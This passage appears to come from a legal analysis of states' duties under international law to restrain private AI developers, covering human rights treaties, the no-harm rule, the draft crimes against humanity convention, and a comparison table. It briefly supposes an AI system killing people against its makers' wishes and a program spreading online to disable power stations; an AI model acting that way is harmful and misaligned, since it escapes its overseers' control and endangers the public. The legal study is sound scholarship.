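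The Human Rights Committee takes the wider view that a state must protect people abroad from companies based on its territory if the effect on their lives is direct and reasonably foreseeable (General Comment 36). The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a similar approach to environmental damage in 2017. The United States denies that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects people outside a state's own territory, and China has never ratified it.

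Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom lets individuals complain to the Committee, but both have agreed that other states may do so if those states have accepted the same procedure. Such a state could therefore already bring a complaint about American AI laboratories without American consent to that particular case. The Committee would then try to help the two governments reach a settlement but could not impose one. No state appears ever to have used this procedure under the Covenant, perhaps because few governments want to accuse others of violations that they could be accused of themselves.

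### Harm in other countries

Under the no-harm rule, a state must use due diligence to stop activities on its territory from causing significant harm in other states. In the classic case, fumes from a private company's smelter in British Columbia crossed the border and damaged land in Washington State, and in 1941 arbitrators held Canada responsible.

A company may explore the international seabed for minerals only if a state sponsors it. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 10,000 people, worried that it could not afford to pay for damage by a company it sponsored. After Nauru raised the issue, the International Seabed Authority asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the law of the sea tribunal, for an advisory opinion on how much a state must do about a private company it sponsors.

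The Chamber answered in 2011 that a sponsor is not automatically liable for what the company does. The sponsor must do its best to keep the company within the rules, which means passing laws, supervising the company and enforcing its obligations. Signing a contract is not enough. The standard is stricter for riskier activities, and measures that were once adequate may become inadequate as knowledge improves. The Chamber also included precaution in due diligence, so a sponsor fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" because the evidence is incomplete.

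The Chamber generally held rich and poor sponsoring states to the same obligations because it feared that companies would otherwise look for "sponsoring States of convenience". AI developers could similarly move to countries with few rules, so this reasoning applies well to them. But the legal basis does not apply to them, because the sponsors' duties come from the law of the sea treaty, and no treaty requires an AI company to find a state sponsor.

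The climate opinion has a broader basis. The International Court of Justice held unanimously in July 2025 that customary law obliges every state, including those that have not joined the climate treaties, to prevent significant harm to the climate system and other parts of the environment. The judges described the standard of due diligence as stringent because the threat is serious. A state may breach this duty by failing to limit emissions from private companies, or by licensing and subsidising fossil fuels. As with the duty to prevent genocide, a state that has suffered no injury may complain of a breach.

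This looks like the duty that people worried about AI want, with AI models in place of emissions. But the Court was interpreting environmental law, which has decades of treaties and a scientific consensus behind it, while AI has neither. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on hazardous activities cover harm to people and property as well as nature, and would have states authorise risky activities in advance, assess them and warn the countries they might affect. However, the articles apply only to harm from an activity's "physical consequences". That would presumably include harm from a germ that escaped from a laboratory run by AI, but it is much less clear whether it would include harm from a program that spread through the internet and disabled power stations.

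Governments have also resisted a binding rule on cyber operations. In 2015, experts from 20 governments agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations, but they listed this as a voluntary norm.

Still, the no-harm rule has origins outside nature conservation. The *Corfu Channel* case concerned sailors killed by mines, and the Court relied on every state's duty not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. It would be strange if Canada had to protect trees in Washington from a smelter but could ignore a machine that might kill people there. The basic rule therefore probably covers an AI laboratory that a government knows is dangerous to people abroad. It is less certain that precaution and the stringent climate standard also apply.

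The no-harm rule has a timing problem too, because a state usually breaches it only once there is harm. The duty to assess risks applies earlier. In 2015 the Court found that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road beside a river on the border with Nicaragua without first assessing the effects. Nicaragua won on this point without proving that the road had caused it significant harm. If the same duty extends to AI, another state could complain as soon as a host state let a company train a dangerous model without an assessment.

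A state bringing a claim under customary law could not rely on Article IX of the Genocide Convention, so both states would have to accept the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in some other way. The United Kingdom and Canada have accepted it in advance for many disputes, with conditions. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, after Nicaragua had sued it, and China has not accepted the Court's jurisdiction in this general way.

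### Crimes against humanity

A plan to kill everyone would fit the definition of crimes against humanity better than the definition of genocide. The International Law Commission's *Crimes against humanity* (2019) contains draft articles for a treaty on these crimes. Their definition comes almost word for word from the statute of the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals. The crimes are acts such as murder, extermination and enforced sterilisation, committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on "any civilian population". The victims' nationality is irrelevant, and the attack does not have to be military. A single act of great magnitude can count as a widespread attack.

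The definition still requires a deliberate attack, and international judges have held that civilians must be its main target, not incidental victims. A founder who risks everyone's lives while hoping for a good outcome is therefore not attacking them, and a founder who foresees their deaths as a side effect of building a better mind probably isn't either. The definition would also exclude killings by an AI system that acted against its makers' wishes.

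The attack must also follow the policy of a state or an organisation. Governments added this condition when they negotiated the International Criminal Court's statute in 1998, because some feared that a wave of unrelated crimes would otherwise qualify. The policy need not be written down, and judges can infer it from what happened. The condition is meant to exclude people who act on their own criminal plan without encouragement or direction from a government or group.

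An AI company has directors, staff and money, and looks like an organisation in the ordinary sense. But in 2010 judges of the International Criminal Court disagreed about what the word means, in a case about the violence after Kenya's 2007 election. The majority asked whether the group could carry out acts that infringe basic human values. Judge Hans-Peter Kaul, dissenting, thought that it must have some of the qualities of a state. A laboratory whose directors agreed to exterminate humanity would meet the majority's test but perhaps not Kaul's. An employee who stole a model and acted alone would meet neither. (The Genocide Convention does not mention a policy, so it could cover the employee if he or she meant to destroy a listed group.)

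The appeal judges of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia concluded in 2002 that customary law has no policy requirement. Critics have disputed this. The draft allows for broader definitions but does not adopt one.

Each state would have to prevent these crimes through "effective legislative, administrative, judicial or other appropriate preventive measures" in territory under its jurisdiction, and by cooperating with other states. The International Law Commission based the general duty on the 2007 Srebrenica judgment and used the same tests of influence and due diligence. Its commentary repeats that judgment's rule that a state is responsible only if the crime takes place, so the dispute about timing would remain unless the negotiators settled it.

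The draft would cover AI companies better than the Genocide Convention does in two respects. It would require states to establish the criminal, civil or administrative liability of companies, where appropriate and where their legal systems allow it. It would also make civilian superiors criminally responsible if they had reason to know that their subordinates were about to commit the crime and did not take reasonable steps to stop them.

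The proposed treaty on crimes against humanity does not bind anyone yet. In December 2024 the General Assembly decided to hold a conference on it in 2028 and 2029. The United Nations timetable shows that a preparatory committee met in January 2026 and will meet again in April 2027 to work on a combined text. Governments had until 30 April 2026 to suggest changes, and *Will the Crimes Against Humanity Convention Address Disability?* (Lord, McInnes and colleagues, 2026) counts 64 proposed amendments. *In Ergänzung zu Rom* (Wetzel, 2026) reports that more than 80 states spoke when the Assembly's legal committee discussed the conference in October 2026. Negotiators plan to finish in 2029.

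The duty to prevent crimes against humanity might be changed or dropped. Pezzano (2026), in *The collective dimension of the obligation to prevent crimes against humanity*, found that Japan and Nigeria want to delete the paragraph that states it, although Japan's reason is that other articles cover the point. China, Russia and Iran want the article on prevention to mention national law, which Pezzano sees as a possible attempt to narrow the duty. Colombia and Brazil want to add due diligence to the text. Several other states, including The Gambia, want to add a body to monitor compliance.

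It is also uncertain whether the main host states will join. An American delegate said in October 2025 that Washington was "still considering our specific views", according to Opinio Juris' *Critical Juncture for the Proposed Crimes Against Humanity Treaty* (2026). The draft would let states take disputes to the International Court of Justice, but any state could opt out when joining. The United States and China could therefore avoid the Court's jurisdiction, as they did with their reservations to Article IX of the Genocide Convention.

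States may already have a duty to prevent crimes against humanity under customary law. The Court left that question open in 2007. Germany's proposal treats prevention as one of the most fundamental rules of international law, from which no state may depart. If Germany is right, a host state could not wait for the treaty before stopping a laboratory that planned a massacre.

### How the duties compare

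The table shows how each duty would apply to a private AI developer in its host state.

| Duty | Trigger | Intent needed | Reach over private firms | States bound | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent genocide | A serious risk of genocide that the state knows of or should know of | Intent to destroy a protected group | Yes, as far as the state has influence | 153 parties, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom | International Court of Justice, but only with consent for the United States and China |
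| Protect life under the Covenant | A reasonably foreseeable threat to life | None | Yes, through regulation | More than 170 parties, including the United States and the United Kingdom but not China | Human Rights Committee, whose findings do not bind |
| Protect life under the European Convention | A dangerous activity, or a real and immediate risk to particular people | None | Yes, through regulation | 46 European states, including the United Kingdom and France | European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind |
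| Prevent harm in other states | A risk of significant harm across a border; unsettled for AI | None | Yes, through due diligence | All states | International Court of Justice, if both states accept its jurisdiction |
| Prevent crimes against humanity, as drafted | Probably a serious risk of the crime, as with genocide | A deliberate attack on civilians, under a state's or organisation's policy | Yes, and states would make companies liable where appropriate | None until the treaty is in force; a customary duty is disputed | International Court of Justice, unless a state opts out |
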